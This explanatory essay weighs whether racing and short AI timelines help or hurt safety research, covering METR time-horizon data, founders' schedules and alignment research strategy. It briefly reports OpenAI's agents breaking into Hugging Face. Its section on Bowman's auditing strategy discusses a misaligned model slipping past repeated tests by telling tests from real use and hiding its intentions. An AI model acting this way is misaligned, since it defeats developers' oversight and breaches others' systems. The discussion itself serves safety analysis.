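# Short Timelines and Racing in AI: Does Speed Help or Hurt Safety Research?

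## What is the question, and which kinds of speed does it involve?

By the usual account, AI company founders and safety researchers are both in a hurry because they expect powerful systems soon. The founders want to build these systems before their rivals do, and the researchers want to work out how to make them safe before they arrive. Faster building leaves safety researchers less time, but it also gives them stronger systems to study and work with. People who know the field well disagree about whether haste helps or hurts safety research.

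The two groups also overlap. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, sits on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, but reports that most people in the AI safety community still think such events are more likely a few years away.

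Measurements of AI progress serve both public oversight and competition between companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, tests AI models so that the public and policymakers can follow the pace of progress. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have competed to outdo each other on METR's best-known chart, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive asked for the technology to slow down, but METR then found the company's own models improving about twice as fast as before.

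### The basic terms

Timelines are beliefs about how many years remain until AI reaches some stated level, so two people who both say "2027" may be predicting different things if they have different levels in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, distinguishes several endpoints, including when a system has particular abilities and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two levels, an AI that can take over AI research and a broader one that could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, its forecasters all thought the research AI would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down much. They gave only a 35–65% chance that the broader one would arrive before 2028.

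Capabilities are what an AI system can do, safely or not. Safety research is work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes testing them and studying their inner workings. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

A frontier company trains models at or near the highest level of capability. A race dynamic exists when each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, because it fears that rivals will get ahead. This can happen even if no developer wants to be reckless.

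The safety window is the time left for safety research before systems arrive that would be dangerous without it. It may be shorter than someone's timelines suggest, since a system could do great harm well before it could do every job. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If human-level AI came in 2040 and takeoff lasted three months, researchers would have many years to prepare but almost no time to study systems at or above human level. If it came in 2028 and takeoff lasted ten years, they would have little time to prepare but a decade to study such systems.

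### Four meanings of "speed"

"AI is moving fast" can refer to how quickly capabilities improve across the whole field, how often one company releases new models, or how many safety researchers there are and how much each gets done in a month. It may also mean only that people believe time is short, whether or not it is.

In the autumn of 2026, these kinds of speed visibly diverged. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR published the results on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

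In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, based on the company's public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump at the model Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

People changed their beliefs after AI progress had sped up, and some did so all at once. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had put his median date for an AI that can take over AI research at around 2030, but moved it to 2027 after METR's report. The acceleration had already been under way for about a year, and only the evidence available to him changed on November 5.

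The working pace of safety researchers changed on a different schedule. At OpenAI, documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Growth picked up after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That security incident did more to speed up the work than any forecast published in November, since the increase came before November.

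Release schedules, capability progress and beliefs about timelines can change separately. A company that delays a release by three months may not slow capability progress at all if it uses the model internally during that time to build the next one. A researcher's timelines can also shorten overnight without any change in how much time she actually has.

### How much safety work fits into the window

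A simple sum helps to keep these things apart. Let $T$ be the number of years in the safety window, $R_y$ the number of safety researchers in year $y$, and $P_y$ how much each of them gets done in that year compared with the first year. The safety work done in the window is

$$W = \sum_{y=1}^{T} R_y \times P_y$$

Capability progress across the field largely sets $T$. Pacing is an attempt to raise $T$ by deliberately limiting that progress so that safety work can keep up. The working pace of researchers is $R_y$ times $P_y$. Belief affects the formula's terms only through what people do because of it. It may draw more people into safety research, which raises $R_y$, or push companies to build faster, which lowers $T$.

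The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 100 researchers throughout.

| Safety window | Productivity, year by year | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 1 every year | 800 |
| 4 years | 1 every year | 400 |
| 4 years | grows by half each year: 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | about 813 |
| 4 years | doubles each year: 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,500 |
| 8 years | doubles every second year: 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8 | 3,000 |

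The claim that speed can help safety rests on growth in research productivity. If productivity stays flat, halving the time available halves the work done. If it grows by half each year, four years produce slightly more work than eight years at the starting rate, and if it doubles each year, they produce nearly twice as much.

But in the last row, productivity rises because the models get better, and the slower world passes through the same models while spending twice as long with each. The slower world therefore gets twice as much safety work done, 3,000 against 1,500. The short window can come out ahead only if speed brings something the slower path would not eventually bring, such as more recruits or more money for each researcher. Comparing a fast world that has excellent AI assistants with a slow world that has none is therefore biased towards the fast one.

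The sum is crude in other ways. It counts eight researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for eight, which is wrong wherever research needs serial time, the calendar time taken by steps that each depend on the one before. It leaves out overhang, which is unused potential, such as stockpiled computing power, that could make progress jump when a restraint ends. It also doesn't include an estimate of how much work would be enough.

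Real values for the terms are hard to find, especially for productivity. OpenAI's 77% rise in safety workweeks is a reasonable proxy for $R_y$ at one company, and by itself it would make up for a window a little over two-fifths shorter. For $P_y$, the company provides only indirect evidence. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But that figure covers research in general rather than safety research specifically, and success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

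Asking the researchers doesn't settle the question either. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, Infobae reports. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated a doubling in the speed of the company's capability progress.

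### How fast capabilities are advancing

The most widely used measure of capability progress is the time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped to introduce at METR. It expresses what an AI can do through the length of the tasks it can handle, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

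$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $k$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do everything a person does in two hours. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer, rather than a colleague who knows the code. The 50% success rate applies across tasks, not to each one. GPT-5,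 which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In March 2025 Ziegler and colleagues put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports the newest figure, about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a bit more than threefold at a doubling time of seven months. On tasks with checkable answers, the strongest public models now have a horizon of most of a working week.

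Even forecasters who follow AI progress closely have underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She also cautioned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

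That caution applies generally, since the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a possible bias that the check did not cover.

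A tenfold rise in the horizon also may not represent the same amount of progress each time. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Since the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, the trend overstates earlier progress more than recent progress. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that, like the degree Celsius, is the same size everywhere on the scale, so how fast AI seems to improve always depends partly on the measure used.

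The more damaging objection is that the tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because OpenAI's records of its own research work point the same way as the chart. Its agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two- to four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months.

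On OpenAI's real tasks, the agents succeeded just under 50% of the time when the tasks took two to four hours, so their time horizon was far shorter than a working week. The gap is larger at 80% reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at that reliability rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update included only a few tasks that call for judgment and have no checkable answer. One of them was a piece of safety research in which the models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had fallen clearly below it.

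## Do AI founders and alignment researchers really work as if time were short?

AI founders do work as if time were short, but most of them hurry because of limited money and competition rather than a forecast of when AI will match people. Many alignment researchers base their work on such a forecast, and it has changed which projects and careers they choose.

### What sets a founder's clock

A startup usually spends more than it earns. Founders call the time until the money runs out their runway, and they calculate it by dividing the cash in the bank by the monthly loss. A company that has $4.8 million and loses $200,000 a month has a runway of 24 months. If finding new investors takes six months, it has only 18 months to reach whatever they want to see, such as a certain level of sales. Hiring more people to get there sooner also shortens the runway.

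The standard advice to startups is to expect a new funding round every 18 to 24 months, according to *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* by Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups. In Carta's data for the last quarter of 2025, the median wait between a startup's seed round and its Series A, usually its first large investment, was 1.9 years. The company in the example would have had about a month's money left by then. The median leaves out startups that never raised a Series A, so it makes the outlook at the seed stage look better than it is.

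The time between startups' venture rounds grew after 2021, and AI investment has only recently begun to shorten it. Walker's *Planning to Raise VC Every 18 Months Is Planning to Fail* (July 2025) put the median well above two years, with AI companies somewhat faster. Walker's *Ignore Headlines About Startups Raising A Rounds in Six Months* (October 2025) found that only a small fraction of more than 3,000 startups had gone on to raise an A round in under 18 months.

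The deals that make headlines are real but rare. Mondaq's *The Art Of The Two-Step* describes AI startups that sell shares to a lead investor and then, three to eight weeks later, sell more at a far higher price. Carta had counted just 20 such deals in the previous six to twelve months. They still put pressure on other companies, because a high valuation makes it easier to recruit engineers. Chittum (2026) reported in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* that by November 2026, Series A rounds had become much larger without giving founders more attempts.

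Many AI startups build on models that frontier companies own, and the next model may do by itself what the startup's product does. Ajay Kalia, who runs a startup in Boston, has to rethink his work every few months as the models change, according to Mint's *Startup founders are working harder than ever to keep up*. New models arrive about that often. Between early March and late November 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, with at least two models in between, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which the newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* covers.

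Founders can also plan around forecasts of AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* projects that in 2027, if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks. A founder who starts a two-year product assuming that models can't do such tasks may have to abandon it halfway. Some founders think the opportunity will last only two or three years, according to World Journal's *周上七天班比中國「996」更卷 加州AI新創公司曝2殘酷現實*. They can believe the market will close that soon without expecting AI to match people at everything.

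### How long they work

The best-known schedule is "996": 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours. The term comes from China, where the authorities have since declared the practice illegal. In August 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" model* that the schedule had reached California, and Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm at AI startups. According to World Journal, the recruiting startup Mercor requires six days a week, and the head of Browser Use, which makes tools that let AI operate web browsers, works every day from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m.

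People who talk to reporters about their hours are often proud of them, so these cases can't show how common the schedule is. Spending records are a better check. In *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025), the corporate card company Ramp compared how San Francisco businesses' restaurant and delivery transactions were spread over the week in January to August 2025 and in the same months of 2024. The share made between noon and midnight on Saturdays jumped, while in New York it rose only about a quarter as much.

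Ramp concludes that 996 is real, but its data show only that more people at San Francisco companies were charging Saturday meals to the company card. The charges don't show whether those people worked 12-hour days, and they rose across industries, not only in technology. Still, Ramp had seen no such increase in earlier years, and this one came in the same year as the reports of longer hours.

At the frontier companies, hours seem to be at least as long. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from October 2025, reports 80 to 100 hours a week. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes at more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026). Crónica's *La inteligencia artificial impulsa jornadas de 60 horas y despidos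 masivos* (2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin recommended 60 hours a week to staff working on the company's Gemini models. In the same memo, he wrote that the final race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human abilities, was under way.

Much of this overwork is voluntary. According to Zimo's *Razvoj AI-a uzima svoj danak*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees a mixture of competition and passion at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he says people burn out and can only keep up the pace for a while.

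AI agents give founders a newer reason to stay up late. An agent that finishes a task at 3 a.m. sits idle until someone gives it another. Aditya Sharma, who co-founded a company that makes troubleshooting software, told the Journal that he loses too much when his agents are blocked for eight hours. Peter Pezaris, on his fifth startup, estimates that his company moves 30 times faster with agents, and he typically works from 7:30 a.m. to 2 a.m. The better the tools get, the more output a founder loses by going to bed. Founders would lose that output even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, so their long hours are poor evidence of what they believe about timelines.

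Long hours are also poor evidence of progress. The economist John Pencavel says that output per hour drops sharply once people work more than 50 to 60 hours a week, World Journal reports. Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, thinks founders are wrong to demand 996 from their staff but would hardly back a founder who worked less than 70 to 80 hours a week, according to bGlobal's *996*. In *I'm not doing 996*, Verna, who works at an AI company, writes that she feels the pressure to move faster every day but doubts that the extra hours give anyone an advantage. She keeps meeting talented people who hesitate to join AI companies because they have children.

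### The researchers' clock is a forecast

A founder can calculate when the company will run out of money, but an alignment researcher has to estimate when dangerous AI will arrive or use someone else's estimate, and those estimates have changed a lot.

| When | Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Ajeya Cotra | AI that transforms the world | about 2040 |
| Early 2025 | Ajeya Cotra | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | about 2031 to 2033 |
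| Early 2025 | Forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold | AGI | about 2030 |
| Early 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AGI | by about 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Eli Lifland | AI able to take over AI research | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland | AI able to take over AI research | 2027 |

The last column covers different events, so it doesn't show one trend. But Lifland and Cotra each changed their date for a single event, and both moved it earlier. By early 2025, Cotra's estimate for remote jobs was at least five years earlier than her 2023 estimate.

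None of these forecasts comes from a representative sample of alignment researchers. Metaculus and Manifold combine the views of whoever chooses to take part. Altman and Amodei run companies that benefit when investors expect AGI soon. People who publish their timelines may also expect AGI earlier than colleagues who don't, which would make the field's timelines look shorter than they are.

### What researchers changed

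A shift of a few years matters to someone considering a doctorate. In 2023, Cotra's estimate for remote jobs left at least 13 years, and a five-year doctorate would have used up well under half of that time. By early 2025, her estimate left only six to eight years, so the same degree would take up most of it. Short programmes such as MATS and ARENA look better by comparison, because they train people for alignment research in weeks or months, and many of their students go straight on to look for jobs in the field.

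Organisations changed course too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, left technical alignment research for AI governance after concluding that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgment depends on how hard alignment is as well as how soon AI arrives, so shorter timelines explain only part of the change. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, cites the move as evidence of how seriously the field takes politics, in a reply to an essay by his colleague Stephen Casper.

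In early 2025, AI governance strategists began advising colleagues to give less weight to plans that would take several years and to consider jobs at frontier AI companies. This advice shows that forecasts were influencing plans as well as conversation.

### Hobbhahn's case for faster growth

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He argued that the alignment field was growing far too slowly given what its members believed. He estimated that between 100 and 500 people worked on alignment full time, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and about 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If alignment is about as hard as those projects, the field has to become roughly a thousand times larger.

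If transformative AI arrived in 2040, Cotra's median at the time, three tenfold increases would each have about five years. Hobbhahn thought 2033 or earlier was more likely, and 2033 would allow a little over three years for each. He also wanted the first two increases within three to five years, so that people could gain experience and start research that takes a long time to pay off. He therefore arrived at tenfold growth every two years, a pace that depends as much on his wish to build up early as on his timelines.

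He thought existing organisations could perhaps manage tenfold growth every four years, but that doing it every two years would probably require new ones. His main evidence was the number of good people the field was turning away. Apollo's first hiring round had attracted many more qualified candidates than it could hire, and he guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower estimate was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He argued that little would be lost if a new organisation failed, because most of its staff would otherwise not have worked on safety.

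He also answered those who wanted to save money for the final years before powerful AI. Even if they knew which year would be the last, he wrote, they would need trained people to spend the money on.

Hobbhahn acknowledged that he was biased, having just started such an organisation. His historical comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, and nobody knows whether alignment needs anything comparable. A thousandfold increase could also lower the quality of the work if there were too few experienced people to guide newcomers. He replied that many junior researchers could already mentor others, and that the big companies employ capable mentors who have little time for outsiders. People also dispute whether new safety companies do good overall, and Hobbhahn accepted that some might speed up capabilities.

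His account also suggests that not everyone in the field was in a hurry in 2023. By his telling, funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders were waiting for signs of funding. Most people with a family or an established career wouldn't risk working as independent researchers. Many people believed time was short, but the institutions around them were still hiring without urgency.

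Safety work has since grown quickly, at least at OpenAI. Its safety workweeks rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a little under three years. Hobbhahn's two-year pace would have required a rise of about 115% over the same period, and the four-year pace about 47%. But this is one company in the year of the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the extra weeks may have come from staff who moved over from other work. Hobbhahn also wanted more independent organisations, and even one as well known as METR has remained small.

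### Is there a deadline at all?

Casper objects to the question "What are your timelines?" because it assumes there will be one decisive moment after which people can no longer affect the outcome. He instead expects powerful AI to spread as earlier technologies did, with some developers being malicious or reckless. Solving alignment wouldn't be enough then, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is dangerous in the wrong hands. Engineers made nuclear weapons reliable long ago, but the danger of nuclear war remains because it depends on institutions. He therefore wants the field to work more on government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters, and to expect the work never to end.

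Byrnes replied that alignment is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. He pointed out that scientists were right to invent the strictest laboratory precautions for dangerous viruses, even though some laboratories don't use them. Another commenter argued that the task isn't endless, because once systems much more intelligent than people exist, the problems that hold today's institutions back will look completely different, which leaves a "crunch time" of at most a few decades. Casper answered that people can use this kind of reasoning to justify harmful actions.

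Casper argues persuasively that safety work won't end when someone builds AGI. But a permanent task can still include periods when mistakes are unusually hard to undo, and his argument doesn't rule out that such a period is coming. Even the commenter's deadline leaves much more time than Lifland's. Someone who expects to have a few decades has time for both a doctorate and a long research programme.

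Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with deadline thinking for other reasons. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They also doubt that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, with alignment as only one of several defences.

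This is a good reason to doubt that AGI in 2027 would transform the economy in 2028. It is less reassuring about accidents at the companies that build AI. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without any hospital or regulator adopting them first. And if governments take years to change, building the defences that Kapoor and colleagues want will take years too, so work on them should start soon.

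### Where the two kinds of haste differ

Founders and alignment researchers both fear being late, and both react to what others do, such as a rival releasing a new model or a respected forecaster revising a timeline. A founder who is late loses a market but can often start again, as Pezaris has done several times. Researchers, however, fear a failure so bad that nobody could try again.

Founders and researchers also find out at different times whether they were right to hurry. A founder usually knows within a couple of years, because customers arrive or the money runs out. A researcher who gives up a doctorate because she expects dangerous systems in 2027 may learn in 2028 that she had more time, or, if she was right, may learn it too late to do anything about it.

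Slowing down would also affect founders and alignment researchers differently. If all AI startups stopped working on Saturdays, their relative positions would stay roughly the same, though each would still have to make its money last. Alignment researchers gain no time by agreeing to rest, because they need capability progress to slow, and that depends mostly on other people.

At frontier companies, the distinction between safety researchers and people racing to build AI can disappear. Josh Batson does safety research at Anthropic, studying the inner workings of AI models, while the company races to build more capable ones. PYMNTS quoted him as saying that he and his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

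## How should safety researchers spend their effort if little time may be left?

Josh Batson's hope of fitting 20 years of science into two makes sense only if the work can be compressed. Parallel research can be, because a hundred people can test a hundred models in the time one person takes to test one. But extra people can't speed up serial research, whose steps must be done in order.

### Work that more people can't speed up

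Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put numbers on the difference in 2022. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into independent pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 calendar years. Four people can work on the four chunks side by side, but nobody can finish any one of them in less than 25 years. With enough researchers, the whole job therefore takes

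$$\text{time needed} = \max(5, 25) = 25 \text{ years}$$

If AGI is 26 years away, the field succeeds with a year to spare. But if some researchers find a way to finish all the parallel work, and their method also brings AGI two years closer, AGI arrives after 24 years, when each of the long chunks is still a year short. The field fails despite having done 900 + 4 × 24 = 996 of the 1,000 person-years, and another thousand researchers wouldn't have helped. The field would also have failed if AGI had stayed 26 years away but the long chunks had started two years late.

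Soares aimed the model at colleagues who accept some capability spillover in exchange for safety progress, and at those who want to leave most alignment work until there is something close to AGI to study. The second group expects the field to have attracted the best minds and a lot of money by then, so that even a few calendar years will provide a great many researcher-years. Soares replied that this adds only parallel labour. He thinks alignment may need new concepts of the kind behind general relativity, which tend to come from someone who has spent years rethinking a subject. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that grew up with the flaws of the old concepts. Five years won't be enough if alignment needs three rounds of this.

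He also doubts that the leaders of alignment research speed each other up. In his experience, each new person who can lead a research programme starts a fresh one, and good support perhaps doubles a leader's pace. Extra programmes raise the chance that one of them turns out to be short, but the gain shrinks quickly. Suppose a programme is equally likely to need any length of time from 20 to 60 years. On average, a single programme then takes 40 years, the fastest of four takes 28, and the fastest of nine takes 24, but adding more can never bring the time below 20.

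These numbers are invented, and critics mostly dispute how much of the real work is serial. Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do. Engineering goes much faster when more people join, as it has in wartime. Defenders of the model answer that alignment hasn't reached the engineering stage, because nobody yet knows what a solution would involve. But alignment may not need a full theory. If takeoff is slow and practical methods are good enough for AI at about human level, researchers could use those systems to help develop methods for the next ones.

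Nobody can tell in advance which research is parallel and which is serial, either. A small experiment may answer a question that seemed to need decades of thought, and researchers may learn from parallel work which serial question deserves those decades. Soares offers only a rule of thumb, which is that research is more parallel when it observes how existing systems behave and more serial when it depends on having the right concepts. He doesn't want everyone to move into theory, since he is pessimistic about that too.

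Whatever the exact split, the model implies that a plan will fail if any necessary step takes longer than the safety window, however many researchers are hired. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, even a five-year project begun today would probably finish too late. Someone who accepts both the model and those forecasts has little reason to do such long research and a strong reason to try to gain more time. The move by Soares's institute from technical research into governance is consistent with this reasoning.

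### Many cheap attempts

Other researchers have responded to the shortage of time by speeding up each experiment. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024), who works at Anthropic, describes what he looks for in collaborators who run alignment experiments on language models. He gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 10% to choosing the high-level direction. His ideal collaborator discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

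Perez recommends trying the least demanding test first. A researcher starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If the idea still looks promising, she adds examples to the prompt, then has the model produce many answers and keeps the best, and then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples). Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is generally the last resort because it needs more computing power and more complicated code. Perez wants frequent experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight and the researcher can choose the next one in the morning.

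If each idea has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ ideas works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

which comes to 64% for 20 ideas. Someone who tests an idea every working day gets there in four weeks, while someone who needs two weeks per idea takes 40. Perez thinks hard work pays off in this kind of research for that reason: the first idea that works may be the fifth or the twentieth on the list.

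Miranda's *Velocity in Research*, a set of Stanford course slides adapted from earlier ones by Michael Bernstein, defines velocity as how much a researcher has learned since last week and progress as how far the project has moved. Someone who tried ten creative ideas and saw them all fail has high velocity but has made little progress. Each week, a researcher following this approach picks the question most likely to make the project fail, does only the work needed to answer it, and fakes or simplifies everything else.

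One of the course's examples is a test of the widespread belief that language models gain some abilities in sudden, unpredictable jumps as they grow. A few researchers suspected that the scoring method caused the jumps. They tested this with simple arithmetic problems, which they could generate themselves, first changing only the scoring rule and then making the test longer. A model that can solve one problem in a thousand will score zero on a ten-question test 99% of the time, so the ability seems to appear suddenly when a larger model scores above zero. On the longer test, the weaker models no longer scored zero.

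Some students now learn to work this way from the start. MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, lists "designing fast experimental loops" among the skills its course teaches.

The arithmetic example also shows the risk of haste, since the ten-question test was very quick but gave a misleading result. Perez suggests shrinking slow tests to 1,000 examples, or even 300. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 300 examples, compared with three with 1,000. A 300-example test is therefore enough to detect large effects, but not to reliably distinguish small ones from chance.

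Trying many ideas adds to the problem. Suppose again that one idea in 20 works, and that each useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. A researcher who tests 20 ideas should expect one real success and about one false one. Retesting the apparent successes on new examples would expose most of the false ones with little extra work, but people who are judged on speed have a reason to skip it.

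Results also go out of date. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, a study that ran from March to late November would have been at least three models behind when it came out. Perez allows two to four weeks or more just to write a paper. Working faster helps, but so does choosing questions whose answers will still apply to later models, which usually takes more thought at the start.

The advice differs on what to do when a project gets stuck. Miranda warns against dropping it after a bad week, because the next project will get stuck too. She also warns against letting shortcuts pile up until they slow everything down. Perez is fine with people switching once returns diminish. In the discussion under his guide, one commenter goes further, saying language model researchers should rarely stay stuck because there are easier discoveries to make elsewhere. That is probably good advice for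 an individual who wants results, but it is worrying for the field, because nobody will work on Soares's 25-year chunks if everyone leaves when the work gets hard.

### A safety strategy for a short deadline

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by alignment researcher Sam Bowman, sets out a strategy based on trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy is meant for early AGI, systems about as capable as human experts in some important areas.

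The developers train a model and audit it at several points with many methods, such as studying its inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, rewind the training to before the problem arose, change something and try again. They release the model once the audits find nothing more, keep watching it, and retrain it if new signs appear. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks so hard.

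Bowman agrees with Soares that a deep understanding of alignment could take many years. But he thought models that could automate much of AI research were plausibly only a couple of years away, and he didn't expect competing companies to wait for that understanding. He therefore bets that developers can detect misalignment even if they can't predict which training methods will produce it. He acknowledges that this approach "largely gives up" on making principled, highly confident arguments that a system is safe.

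Repeating the same tests also weakens them. Each time developers retrain a model that failed and test it again, a misaligned model has another chance to pass. If every attempt produced a misaligned model and each test missed it 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of one passing within three attempts would be about 66%.

| Number of tests | Chance of slipping through in one attempt | In five attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
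|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 38% | almost certain |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 52% |

Bowman reaches much the same conclusion without numbers. He thinks developers with only two or three tests could fail within a handful of rounds, while those with excellent versions of all the methods he lists could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times. Repeating it that often would require better tests than the ones in the table.

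The calculation also assumes that the tests fail independently. A model that could tell tests from real use might pass all six. Bowman thinks this would be extremely hard for a model that isn't much more capable than people, since it would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the parts of its inner workings that people can read. He expects his assumptions to fail for systems far beyond human level, and hopes that AI will by then be doing much of the safety research.

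Even this strategy needs time. If every retry means throwing away much of an expensive training run, developers need to be free to take as long as the loop requires, and Bowman says the plan fails if competition doesn't allow that. He and Soares agree that theory is slow but disagree about whether people can handle the first dangerous systems safely without it.

### Leaving work for AI to finish

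Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that long-term research could be useful even if timelines are short, because people could give even a hopelessly unfinished agenda to AI systems to continue. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov has in mind theoretical fields such as decision theory, which might take people decades to turn into practical methods.

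Commenters raised several objections. One thought short timelines still cut the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten, since it takes time away from work on systems that already exist. A mistaken agenda might also send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Companies may never assign their AI researchers to an agenda that their leaders don't respect. Someone replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead, but that would help less if companies kept their best models and most of their computing power for themselves. The AI might also be untrustworthy, which matters most in fields where people can't easily check its work.

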